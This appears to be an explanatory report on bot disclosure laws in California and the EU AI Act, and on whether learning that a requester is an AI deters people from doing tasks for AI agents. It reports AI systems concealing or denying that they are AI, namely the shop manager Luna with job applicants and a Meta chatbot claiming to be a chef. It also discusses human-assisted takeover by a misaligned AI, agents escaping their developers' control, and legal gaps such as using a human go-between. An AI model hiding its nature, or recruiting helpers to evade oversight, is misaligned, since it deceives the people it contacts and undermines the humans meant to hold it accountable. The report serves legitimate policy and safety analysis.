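# Bot disclosure laws and whether knowing a requester is an AI deters human helpers

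## What is a bot disclosure law, and why might it matter when an AI asks people for help?

A bot disclosure law requires whoever runs an automated system to tell the people it contacts that they are dealing with a machine. California adopted one in 2018, and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains another. California's legislators worried mainly about bots posing as crowds of real people on social media. Since then, AI systems have also begun asking people to do tasks, often for money, and it is still unclear how far disclosure laws cover these requests.

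An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as email and payment accounts. Suppose one messages a stranger and offers $25 to collect a parcel, and the message reads like any other odd-job offer. Does the law entitle the stranger to know that a machine sent it, and would knowing change the stranger's answer?

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people and pay them. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job offers publicly visible there on 20 February and found a median price of $25 per worker. At least 99 of the offers came through channels built for software, but people can use those channels too, so this doesn't show how many requesters were AIs. The site's own data didn't show it either, because the field for the type of poster read "human" on 300 of the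 303 offers, including all 99. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers have "no reliable signal" of who or what is hiring them.

At least one AI agent has predicted that disclosure would probably deter job applicants. Luna, which manages a shop in San Francisco for the safety startup Andon Labs, advertised for staff and did not always disclose that it was an AI unless applicants asked. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna's explanation that putting the fact in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". This was a language model's guess, and nobody tested it by running the advertisement with and without the disclosure.

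In this report, the requester is whoever asks for a task, whether a person, an AI agent or a person using one. The helper is the person who does it, paid or unpaid. A disclosure, or label, is a notice that the person contacted can perceive and that identifies the other party as an AI. The acceptance rate is the share of people asked who agree. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account where substantially all of the actions are not those of a person, while experimenters use the word for any automated partner. The experimenters' sense is more useful outside the context of the statute.

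### Where disclosure rules came from

The computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a bot disclosure law in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), before the statutes were passed. He named it after the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Under his proposal, designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. It should identify itself even to another AI, so that a buyer's bot could distinguish a dealer from the dealer's bot.

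Walsh acknowledged that the 1865 act was a flawed precedent. It restricted vehicles more than safety required, the railways profited from it, and Parliament withdrew it in 1896. He also granted that concealment might sometimes do good, for instance in interactive fiction or, more controversially, in companions for the elderly. He argued for disclosure because a new technology is most dangerous while society is still adjusting to it, and because people credit machines with abilities and feelings that they lack. Most of his examples concern cars, voice assistants, online poker and machine-written text, but he also warned that an AI impersonating someone we trust might "trick us to do their bidding", which would be a malicious version of the parcel case.

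Two years later Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, offered three rules for AI in a New York Times essay that The Community Voice (2017) reprinted. The second was that an AI system must clearly disclose that it is not human. In Communications of the ACM he applied the rule to Twitter chatbots and poker bots. He paired it with a rule that an AI is subject to all the laws that bind its human operator, so "the AI did it" would be no excuse.

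The 2016 US presidential election turned the idea into legislation. Social media bots wrote 19 percent of all tweets about the election, about 3.8 million, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (2018). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 1001* (2018), cites Oxford research that found a similar share, with highly automated accounts generating close to 18 percent of Twitter traffic about the election. The Oxford team counted an account as highly automated if it tweeted 450 times or more with a related hashtag and user mention during the collection period. A very active person could also reach that threshold, so the share is approximate.

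State senator Robert Hertzberg's bill responded to accounts like these. The March 2018 draft covered any online communication by a bot "with the intention of misleading" people who had not been told it was a bot. The version that became law covers only deception meant to influence a sale or a vote. Both versions grew out of a worry that thousands of accounts could pose as members of the public and shift opinion by seeming numerous. A single AI agent asking one person to fetch a parcel is a different case, because it can do so without misrepresenting public opinion.

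A closer precedent for the parcel case came while the bill was still before the legislature. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, which Leviathan (2018) described in *Google Duplex* as a system for accomplishing real-world tasks over the phone. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of it calling a hair salon and a restaurant. The staff who answered apparently did not know they were speaking to a machine, which put "ummm" and "aaah" into its sentences. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying", as Fortune (2018) reported, and within days Google promised to build in disclosure. Later calls kept the hesitations but opened, according to Scientific American, with "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client".

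Unlike election bots, which were used to reach an audience, Duplex called to book a table for a client and needed a person to write the booking down. The receptionist was a helper in the sense used above, if only for a minute and as part of the job. The dispute was about whether a helper has a right to know who is asking, and hardly anyone considered whether a receptionist who knew the caller was an AI would hang up.

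### Why the question arises in AI safety

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that AI agents can overcome much of the limitation of not having a body by hiring people. Through a freelance platform, an agent can get a worker to do things it can't do itself, such as drive a car, move objects, meet someone, or smell whether food has gone off. The agent only needs its user's payment card or the login to an account. Krook argues that agents can therefore act in the physical world before robots improve, which earlier writers had assumed they could not.

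An AI agent also has no legal identity. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises the hiring party on RentAHuman as a person. In practice, a person or company usually takes on the agent's legal role. Luna picked the shop's two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them. An agent without such a backer would need people willing to deal with it informally or sign documents on its behalf.

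These two limitations matter to people who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In a human-assisted takeover, a misaligned AI gains power partly through people who act for it. Semafor notes that AI safety activists have often warned that agents without bodies could become dangerous this way, by paying humans to work for them. But if an AI needs people, they can refuse. Reluctance to take orders from a machine might therefore slow such a takeover, and a disclosure law seems an easy way to make use of that reluctance, since people can only refuse to work for an AI on those grounds if they know the requester is one.

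How much the brake could do depends on what the helper already knows. A helper may not know who is asking, what the task is for, or both. Krook compares the helper to a member of a heist crew who receives instructions on a need-to-know basis, and he expects criminal liability to depend on what the helper knows. (The law calls someone who unwittingly carries out another's crime an innocent agent.) Mehta and Deshkumar likewise observe that workers on RentAHuman see a description of the task but not the objective behind it.

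A disclosure label identifies only who is making a request. A courier who learns that an AI wants a parcel still doesn't know what is in it or what plan it is part of, and may reasonably treat it like any other parcel. Someone who has knowingly sided with an AI, out of conviction or for a share of the proceeds, learns nothing new from the label. Disclosure can therefore only work on people who would otherwise have assumed the requester was human and who mind that it isn't. How many such people there are is an empirical question.

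### Two reasons for a refusal

Suppose the stranger turns down the parcel job. The stranger may dislike working for machines, or the message might have been so clumsy and the address so suspicious that a person sending the same request would also have been refused. Only the first kind of refusal can be attributed to a disclosure law.

The fall in acceptance that the label alone causes, with the requester's behaviour held constant, is the disclosure penalty. The difference in results that comes from how well an AI and a human each ask is the performance gap. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary the requester and the label independently, which means lying to some of the participants:

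| | Helper is told that a person is asking | Helper is told that an AI is asking |
|---|---|---|
| A person is asking | A: true label | B: false label |
| An AI is asking | C: false label | D: true label |

Let each letter stand for the acceptance rate in its cell. The disclosure penalty for an AI requester is C − D, because the same AI asks in the same way and only the label differs. The performance gap is A − C, because the label stays the same and the requester changes. Anyone who simply compares honest humans with honest machines measures A − D, which adds the two together:

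A − D = (A − C) + (C − D)

The sum can be zero even when the label deters people. In an invented example, people agree to 50 percent of requests from a human, 60 percent from an AI that passes as human, and 50 percent from the same AI when it is truthfully labeled. The label lowers the AI's rate by ten points, but the AI's skill at asking offsets the loss, so the honest comparison, A − D, is zero. An observer who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that people do not care who is asking.

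Something similar happened in a laboratory experiment described in *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019). Roughly 700 people played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player can cooperate or exploit the other. The researchers misled half of them about whether their partner was a human or a bot. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions*, some people with a human partner were told it was a bot, and some with a bot were told it was human. Bots drew out more cooperation than humans did, but this advantage disappeared when players believed they faced a bot. The false labels were needed to separate the effect of the partner's play from the effect of what players believed about the partner. A repeated game may not resemble a request to fetch a parcel, however.

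The table also leaves out the most common situation, in which a message doesn't say whether it comes from a person or an AI. Readers then have to guess, and on a site advertised as a place where AI agents hire humans, many will guess correctly, so a label would change little for them. Where people already suspect an AI, C − D therefore probably overstates how much help an AI would lose under a disclosure law, and the overstatement should grow as requests from AIs become more familiar.

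### The chain that the brake depends on

For a disclosure law to cost an AI the help it needs, four things have to go right in sequence.

1. A law covers the request. If the rule applies only to sales and votes, or only to some kinds of system, the agent offering $25 may owe the stranger no notice.
2. The requester shows a true label, and the person notices it. An agent outside its operator's control has little reason to obey, and a notice in small print may go unread.
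3. The person declines because of the label. This is the disclosure penalty.
4. The requester finds no substitute, such as another helper, a higher fee, a human go-between or a machine that can do the job.

The law stops a request only if all four links hold. If each held for half of the requests that had passed the link before it (again an invented figure), the law would stop one request in sixteen. An experiment could therefore find a large disclosure penalty even if the law had very little effect on an AI looking for help. The next questions cover the two laws, the visibility of labels, the experiments on refusal and the supply of other helpers, in the same order as the links.

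Experimenters have concentrated on the third link because it is the easiest to study in a laboratory. The fourth may matter as much. The median offer in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample drew 29 applications, so a typical requester whose first applicant walked away would have had 28 more to try. But having many applicants doesn't guarantee that the job gets done. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* (2026) mentions a job on the same site, paying $40 to pick up a parcel from a post office, that attracted 30 applicants and still went undone.

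## Would California's bot law make an AI say what it is when it asks someone to do a task?

In most cases it would not. California's law, SB 1001 (Business and Professions Code sections 17940 to 17943), took effect on 1 July 2019. It prohibits one kind of deception carried out through a bot and, despite its reputation, doesn't impose a general duty to disclose. Anyone who discloses the bot is exempt from the prohibition, and a request that doesn't involve that kind of deception needs no label.

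### What the law prohibits

A breach of section 17941, as the California Legislature wrote it, has five elements, and a case fails if any one of them is missing:

1. A person uses a bot. "Person" includes companies, governments and other legal entities.
2. The bot communicates online with another person in California.
3. The person using the bot intends to mislead the other about its artificial identity.
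4. The purpose of misleading them is "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication".
5. The deception aims either to prompt a commercial purchase or sale, whether of goods or of services, or to sway someone's vote.

The law requires deception about content, which narrows it a great deal. Suppose an AI agent calls itself Maria and offers a stranger $25 to collect a parcel, and the job, the address and the fee are genuine. The agent has misled the stranger about who is asking but not about the job. A court could decide that "I'm Maria" is part of the content, but then anyone who lied about being human would also have lied about the content, and the requirement would add almost nothing. Courts usually try to avoid readings that make a phrase redundant.

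The definition of a bot also excludes some uses of AI. Someone who asks a language model to draft a message, reads the draft and sends it from their own account probably isn't using a bot, because a person does the posting.

"Online" means appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A job posted on RentAHuman qualifies, while a private email is less certain and an ordinary phone call probably falls outside. The law therefore probably would not have covered Google's Duplex when it phoned a hair salon. California has a separate rule for automated calls, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025). Before an automatic dialling device plays a recording, a live human voice must introduce the call, ask for consent and mention any artificial voice in the recording. This rule applies whether or not the call concerns a sale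 or a vote, but it covers recorded messages, which may not include a system that holds a conversation.

The law firm Perkins Coie points out that it is often hard to know whether someone online is in California. It is easier with errands, because a person who agrees to collect a parcel in Fresno for an AI agent is probably in the state.

Under the law's safe harbour, a person who discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people whom the bot contacts. The statute doesn't prescribe the notice's wording, position or timing, and it doesn't expressly require a bot to answer truthfully when someone asks what it is. Disclosure removes liability under the section even if the bot then lies about the content of its offer, but other laws against fraud would still apply because section 17942 leaves them in place.

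### The ten-million-user threshold

The prohibition in California's bot law applies "online", a term that has no minimum number of users. The threshold of more than ten million monthly US users appears only in the definition of "online platform", a term the prohibition doesn't use. Some summaries wrongly limit the whole law to very large websites. For example, the compliance guide *California Bot Disclosure Law (SB 1001)* states that disclosure is required only on platforms above that threshold.

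The law uses the term "online platform" only once outside its definition, in a clause exempting the service providers of such platforms, including web hosts and internet providers, from any duty. Perkins Coie also connects the ten-million-visitor figure to that exemption. Epiq's *California Online Bot Law* advises that the law isn't confined to social media and applies to any organisation whose bots might reach Californians. A new site where AI agents hire people may have far fewer than ten million visitors, but its size would not exempt deceptive offers made there.

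### Four requests

The parcel job comes closest to the statute's terms. A worker who accepts it sells a service, and the agent's message is meant to bring about that sale. The statute refers to "a purchase or sale of goods or services" and does not specify that the bot must be the seller. Read literally, the law could apply to a bot that hires someone as well as one that sells them something.

No court appears to have tested this reading. It fits poorly with the law's history, which the law firm Perkins Coie takes to show that the law was aimed at deceptive bots in commerce and politics. Another law firm, Steptoe, expected in its guide *No Bots About It* that the law would affect businesses that use bots to sell goods to customers. The reading also suits a one-off errand better than a regular job, since few people would call taking a job a sale of services. Luna, the AI shop manager, was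 filling regular jobs when it advertised for staff.

Even if a court accepted that hiring counts, the agent would break the law only if it also deceived the worker about the content of its message. An accurate offer from "Maria" would be lawful, but a false story about what the parcel contains might not be. Offers on RentAHuman typically describe the task and leave out the objective. That omission isn't obviously deception about the content, so an agent could probably stay within the law by saying very little.

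The law normally doesn't cover unpaid favours. If an AI asks a stranger to photograph a noticeboard for free, nobody is buying, selling or voting. The law could apply if the favour is itself a purchase, such as buying gift cards and reading out the codes.

A request for an employee's password can be seriously deceptive and still fall outside the bot law. If an AI poses as a member of the IT department and invents a fault that needs repair, it lies about both its identity and the content of its message, but handing over a password is neither a sale nor a vote. A message on a company's internal chat system may not be on a "public-facing" application either. Laws on fraud and computer intrusion may well apply, but they wouldn't require the AI to identify itself.

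The law is weakest when no person directs the AI, for instance when an agent has copied itself to a server that its developer doesn't control. Section 17941 applies to a person who uses a bot, and an AI is not a person under section 17940, so an agent that nobody is using can pose as human without anyone breaking the law. The law may also not apply when an agent has an operator but poses as human without being told to. The operator is using a bot, but the law also requires an intent to mislead, and an operator who left the wording to the agent may not have had one. Requests of these two kinds matter most in a human-assisted takeover.

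### Who could sue

SB 1001 doesn't name an enforcer or set a penalty. A case would probably have to go through California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some county and city lawyers can sue under it, according to Public.Law's *Actions for Injunctions by Attorney General, District Attorney, County Counsel*. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have suffered an injury and lost money or property through the unfair competition, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health Cal. Inc*.

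A buyer whom a bot tricks into a bad purchase can often meet that test, but a helper usually can't. Someone who collects a parcel and receives the promised $25 has lost nothing, even if they object to having worked for a machine. A helper who paid their own fare and never received the fee would have a better claim. So even if hiring counts as a sale, enforcement would depend largely on public prosecutors choosing to pursue cases about small errands.

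Section 17941 appears to have led to no court rulings or public enforcement actions. The nearest recent lawsuit was over human "professional chatters" who posed as creators on the subscription site OnlyFans and persuaded users to spend more (Goldman 2025, *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*). OnlyFans defeated the claim, but Goldman expects "many more lawsuits over undisclosed AI online engagements" as AI takes over such conversations.

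Those suits needn't rely on a bot law. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) warns that state attorneys general might treat an undisclosed bot as an unfair or deceptive trade practice even where no statute specifically requires disclosure, though it doubts the merits of such claims. It is also unclear whether consumer law would protect a helper, who supplies a service rather than buying one.

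### The free-speech objection

Legislators who want a wider law have to consider the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) worry mainly that a rule for all bots would burden those that entertain, inform or criticise, when legislators are usually concerned about particular commercial and political harms. They acknowledge that a bot label looks harmless at first, since it neither censors a message nor reveals who is behind an account.

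Lamo and Calo also argue that enforcement could threaten anonymity, because someone accused of running an unlabelled bot might have to prove that they are human, and the easiest way is to reveal who they are. They also fear that private companies and foreign governments could use disclosure rules as a framework for censoring automated speech. They recommend applying existing laws creatively and legislating piece by piece.

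Civil-liberties groups have raised related concerns. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* argues that imprecise labelling laws could suppress the speakers they are meant to protect, without teaching anyone to judge what they read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to AB 410, California's more recent attempt to cover all bots. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, EFF argued that a blanket requirement serves no significant interest and that even sophisticated chatbots are the work of human programmers with speech rights.

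The committee partly agreed. It is reasonable to treat a scripted bot's output as the programmer's speech, because the bot can only repeat what the programmer wrote, but nobody chooses the individual sentences of a generative model. The committee cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media moderation. She suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology loosens the connection between a person and the expression. The committee also quoted a federal appeals court, which said that judges review disclosure requirements less strictly than other limits on speech and "routinely" uphold them. It added that a bot could still discuss any subject once it had identified itself.

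This reply seems fairly strong for AI agents that look for helpers on their own. Nobody wrote the agent's message, and a job offer is further from political speech than an election post is. Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health* reports that Calo himself distinguishes the speech protections for accounts that promote products from those for accounts that spread false or controversial information. But his point about anonymity still applies, because a person who posts odd jobs under a pseudonym could be suspected of being a bot. The committee also conceded that some bots follow a person's own message so closely that a disclosure rule would affect that person's rights. A concurring opinion about content moderation also doesn't settle how a court would treat bot labels.

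Defenders of regulation have mostly proposed changes to the wording of the law. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a commentary on the original bill, accepted that some versions might be unconstitutional but argued that specific revisions would fix the problems. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, recommends expanding the commercial part of SB 1001 so that the law doesn't appear to single out political speech. Legislators who did so could also specify whether that part covers hiring.

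### What AB 410 would have changed

AB 410 would have closed most of these gaps. Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced it in February 2025, and the amended text, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), replaced the ban on deception with a duty to disclose. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it identified itself in its first communication, answered truthfully when asked what it was, and never tried to mislead anyone about its identity. This duty would have applied whether or not the operator intended to mislead, the content was false, or the message concerned a sale or a vote.

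Under the bill, an agent would therefore have had to disclose that it was a bot when it offered money for an errand or asked for a free favour, and probably when it asked for a password. The operator would also have been liable if the agent posed as human without being instructed to, because the bill required operators to ensure that their bots told the truth. But the duty fell on a person, so the bill would not have covered an AI that nobody was using.

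The bill would still have covered only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. The Assembly committee also explained that the word "autonomously" was meant to exempt bots with some form of human oversight, so a requester might have avoided the duty to disclose by having someone approve each message before it went out.

The requirement to answer truthfully addressed a weakness in relying on one notice at the start. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) quotes a WIRED test in which a Meta chatbot insisted it was a real chef even though the chat labeled it as AI. Prosecutors could have sought a court order and $1,000 for each violation, which would have been 40 times the fee for a $25 errand.

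The bill had little visible opposition by the time it reached the Senate. According to LegiScan's *Bots* (2025), the Assembly passed it 77 to 2 in June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0 in July, with Microsoft among its supporters. The Senate Committee on Appropriations, which examines what bills would cost, then warned in its own analysis, *Bots* (2025), of unknown but potentially significant court costs from the new penalty. On 29 August 2025 the committee held the bill, which kept it from a vote of the full Senate. LegiScan gives no reason for the decision. The two-year session ended on 31 August 2026, as *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) records, and AB 410 lapsed with it.

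### Newer rules for particular settings

California hasn't replaced AB 410 with anything as broad, but it has added disclosure duties for particular kinds of chatbot. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) describes as systems able to sustain a relationship with a user over multiple interactions. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a remedy that SB 1001 doesn't offer. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, an operator that knows a user is a minor must repeat the notice every three hours.

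The latest addition, AB 1609, became law on 28 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that the law applies to customer-service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It forbids these businesses from presenting a chatbot as human, and public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says that "everybody hates" these chatbots, which are increasingly common.

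California also has narrower rules for healthcare providers, which Cooley mentions, and for state agencies, which CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026) describes as existing law. Cooley groups New Jersey's bot law with SB 1001 because both prohibit knowingly deceiving consumers in online commercial transactions. The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Who must disclose | When the duty applies | Does it cover a request for help? |
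|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A reasonable user would think the chatbot was human, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Only if the companion asks its own user |
| California AB 1609 | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | A customer is likely to mistake a service chatbot for a person | Only if the chatbot asks a customer it is serving |
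| California healthcare rule | Healthcare providers | AI writes a message to a patient and no licensed or certified provider reviews it | Only if the request is part of such a message |
| California state agency rule | State agencies and departments | Generative AI communicates directly with someone about services or benefits | Only if the request is part of such a message |
| New Jersey bot law | People who use bots to deceive consumers | The deception concerns an online commercial transaction | Doubtful, for the same reason as SB 1001 |

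SB 243 comes closest to covering an AI that recruits people, because a companion chatbot could ask a devoted user to run an errand. Its operator would have to give the notice because of the type of chatbot, regardless of what it asked for. But most people with an AI companion already know it's an AI, so the notice probably wouldn't change their answer. None of these rules would make an AI agent identify itself to a stranger before offering a parcel job. The EU's wider duty would be more useful in that case.

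### Federal law

Congress could widen these duties or remove them. Lamo and Calo note that in 2018 the US Senate was considering the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act, a possible blanket disclosure law. In November 2025, by contrast, Congress was considering a provision in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state laws on AI risks. If broad enough, the provision could have displaced state bot laws too. A coalition of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). California enacted AB 1609 ten months later, and CalMatters' summary of that bill still treats SB 1001's prohibition as existing law.

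## What must an AI agent tell the people it contacts under Article 50 of the EU AI Act?

An AI agent must tell people that it is an AI and, according to official guidelines, whom it is acting for. The duty comes from Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. Unlike California's bot law, it does not require proof of an intent to mislead. It applies whether the agent is asking for a free favour, a password or a paid errand.

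Article 50(1) requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system under their own authority, has no duty under this paragraph. Other paragraphs require providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. An agent's email may need this marking, but the recipient wouldn't see it. Deployers must also tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must label deepfakes and some published texts.

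Many people who use agents for errands are private individuals, and the Act exempts them from a deployer's duties when their use is purely personal and non-professional. The disclosure duty still works for errands because it falls on the provider, who isn't exempt. An agent that books a plumber for a household therefore has to identify itself just as it would for a company.

### The status of the guidelines

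Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July 2026. The full text, C(2026) 5054, is in the Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

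In July the Commission approved only the content of the guidelines. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that they would apply only once formally adopted, after every translation was ready. They were published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). Article 50 itself had applied since August. The guidelines probably still mattered from the start, since Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* expected them to shape what supervisors look for.

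### Which contacts count

A system falls under Article 50(1) if it has four features, which the European Commission explains in turn:

1. It is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office email or a rule-based quick answer doesn't count.
2. The provider intends it to interact. People must be able to give it input, and it must be able to respond in context. A single prompt and a single reply are enough.
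3. The interaction is direct. The system itself reaches the person, for instance by writing and sending messages, typically in real time or close to it.
4. The other party is a natural person, meaning a human being. Someone who answers on behalf of a company counts.

An interaction counts even if the AI starts it. The guidelines include AI content or actions "eliciting a human response", which fits an unsolicited offer of $25 to collect a parcel. The channel makes little difference, because the guidelines mention online interfaces, phone and email. Google's Duplex would be covered if it phoned a hair salon in Lyon, although its call to a salon probably falls outside California's law.

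Job advertisements are a harder case because an agent that posts one invites a response but hasn't yet exchanged anything with anyone. If the first interaction is the agent's reply to an applicant, the notice could come after the applicant has read the advertisement and applied. The guidelines don't discuss job advertisements, so a provider could argue that an agent like Luna, the AI shop manager that didn't disclose it was an AI in some advertisements, may wait until it answers an applicant.

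The website that carries the advertisement probably has no duty of its own. The European Commission says Article 50 does not cover platforms that merely transmit other people's AI content, and only encourages them to keep existing labels.

### Naming the person behind the agent

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines covers any AI agent that can interact with the person instructing it, or with anyone else, while it carries out a task such as making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts or buying things. The European Commission says such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and identify whoever it is acting for, so that people know where a request comes from, who authorised it and who is accountable for the consequences.

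A provider often can't predict whom an agent will contact, since customers use it in settings the provider never sees. In that case, the provider should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself as an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The duty also applies when several agents share a task, so the provider of an agent that plans an errand is still bound by it even if another agent sends all the messages.

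Under paragraph 31, an agent should also identify itself to the user instructing it at every new interaction. It should do so again at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result, including one it got from another agent.

The duty to name the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. A court might decide that the Commission has read too much into the Article. Mondaq's article on the guidelines calls their approach a "decisively agentic reading", and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists the wording on agents among the points that the final version addressed after the May draft. Helpers therefore have a weaker legal claim to know who is behind an agent than to know that it is an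 AI.

It is also unclear how specific the name must be. Duplex's later calls introduced the caller as the Google Assistant, phoning for a client. That greeting might be inadequate for two reasons, because "a client" doesn't identify anyone and the guidelines treat a generic reference to an "assistant" as too ambiguous on its own. Google could reply that its product's name isn't generic.

A helper may find the customer's name more useful than the AI label. Jones Walker objects that a label shows how content was made but not who is responsible for it or what to do if it is wrong. Paragraph 31 partly addresses that objection for agents, because a tradesman who knows the customer's name can send an invoice, check the address or refuse the job. Knowing that a real person is responsible might also reassure someone who would otherwise refuse to help an AI. If so, requiring both the name and the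 label would deter fewer people than requiring the label alone.

A misaligned agent that acts for nobody has no principal it can truthfully name. It could invent one or give the name of a former user. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of electronic credentials that an agent could use to prove its identity and authorisation, perhaps through the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, but don't require them. If people came to expect these credentials, an agent without a principal would have more trouble passing as someone's representative.

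Even a truthful name doesn't reveal the purpose of a task, and Article 50(1) doesn't oblige the agent to explain it.

### When and how the notice must appear

The notice must reach each person no later than their first interaction with the agent. The European Commission applies this rule to every new person, so a colleague who takes over a conversation needs a notice too. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. In its guidelines, the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with children or the elderly, financial or health advice, and companion systems that people may become attached to. Reminders are also likely to be necessary where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and keep control over them.

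An agent must also say that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the exchange suggests that the person may be confused about this. A person who missed the first notice can therefore still find out by asking.

Providers can choose the form, as long as people will notice the information, understand it and be able to tell it apart from its surroundings. An email from an agent might carry an AI label at the top, and a voice assistant might announce at the start of a call that it is an AI. The guidelines list several signals that are not enough on their own:

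- a sentence in the terms and conditions or the documentation
- metadata or a watermark that people can't perceive
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant"
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs", which refers to large language models
- a distinctive tone during a phone call

If a site such as RentAHuman displayed only a general banner saying that AI agents post jobs there, a worker wouldn't know whether a particular offer came from one.

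### Exceptions

The provider need not give notice if it is already obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are interacting with an AI. This standard draws on the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider first identifies who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience, and then considers what an average member of that group would notice. The European Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". People may know that chatbots and agents exist without recognising one when it writes to them. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, but not a help-desk chatbot whose answers might pass for a person's.

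An agent that writes to strangers will rarely qualify for the exception for obvious AI interactions, so the law requires disclosure even to people who have correctly guessed that it is an AI. Its provider can't assume that only experts will hear from it, and the guidelines rule out the exception when the audience includes vulnerable people who are less likely to realize they are dealing with an AI. On a site where both people and AI agents can post jobs, an applicant would also have reason to be unsure which of them posted a given job.

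Another exception covers AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, with safeguards for other people's rights. The guidelines mention an AI undercover agent, which could presumably ask a suspect to arrange a delivery without revealing that it is an AI. Public authorities other than the police can also use the exception. It doesn't apply when the same system is used for other purposes, or to services the public uses to report crimes, such as a police chatbot.

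The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. For example, the European Commission says that a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation needs no notice. An experiment that separates the disclosure penalty from the performance gap needs the same exclusion, because it has to tell some participants that an AI is a person.

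### An email to a locksmith

Suppose Anna, who lives in Vienna, tells a commercial AI agent to get a broken lock replaced, and the agent emails a locksmith. This case has all four features. The email should state, preferably at the top, that an AI agent is writing on Anna's behalf. If the locksmith phones back and asks whether he is talking to a machine, the agent must answer truthfully. If Anna had told the agent to sign as her, she would not have broken Article 50(1), because it doesn't bind her. The provider should have designed the agent to keep the notice despite her instruction.

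If Anna reads the agent's draft and sends it herself, nobody has to tell the locksmith that an AI wrote it. The duty doesn't cover text that humans have properly reviewed and sent, provided they are the main people in the conversation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* describes a similar case in an office, where an AI tool only assists a representative who delivers the final response. But the European Commission warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to get around the duty. If Anna approved forty emails without reading them, that probably wouldn't count as proper review, though the guidelines set no minimum.

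The agent might instead ask Anna's neighbour to ring the locksmith. It must tell the neighbour that it is an AI, but the neighbour does not have to tell the locksmith, because the guidelines exclude cases where a person passes on what the AI produced. This is probably the largest gap in Article 50(1) for anyone worried about an AI recruiting helpers. An agent with one willing go-between could reach many other people without their being told that an AI is involved, and neither the go-between nor the provider would have broken the Article.

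If a property company develops an agent only to arrange repairs in its own buildings, the company is both provider and deployer, and the locksmith is still entitled to the same notice. The guidelines treat an internal assistant for trained staff as obviously AI, but that doesn't apply to the locksmith, who isn't on the staff.

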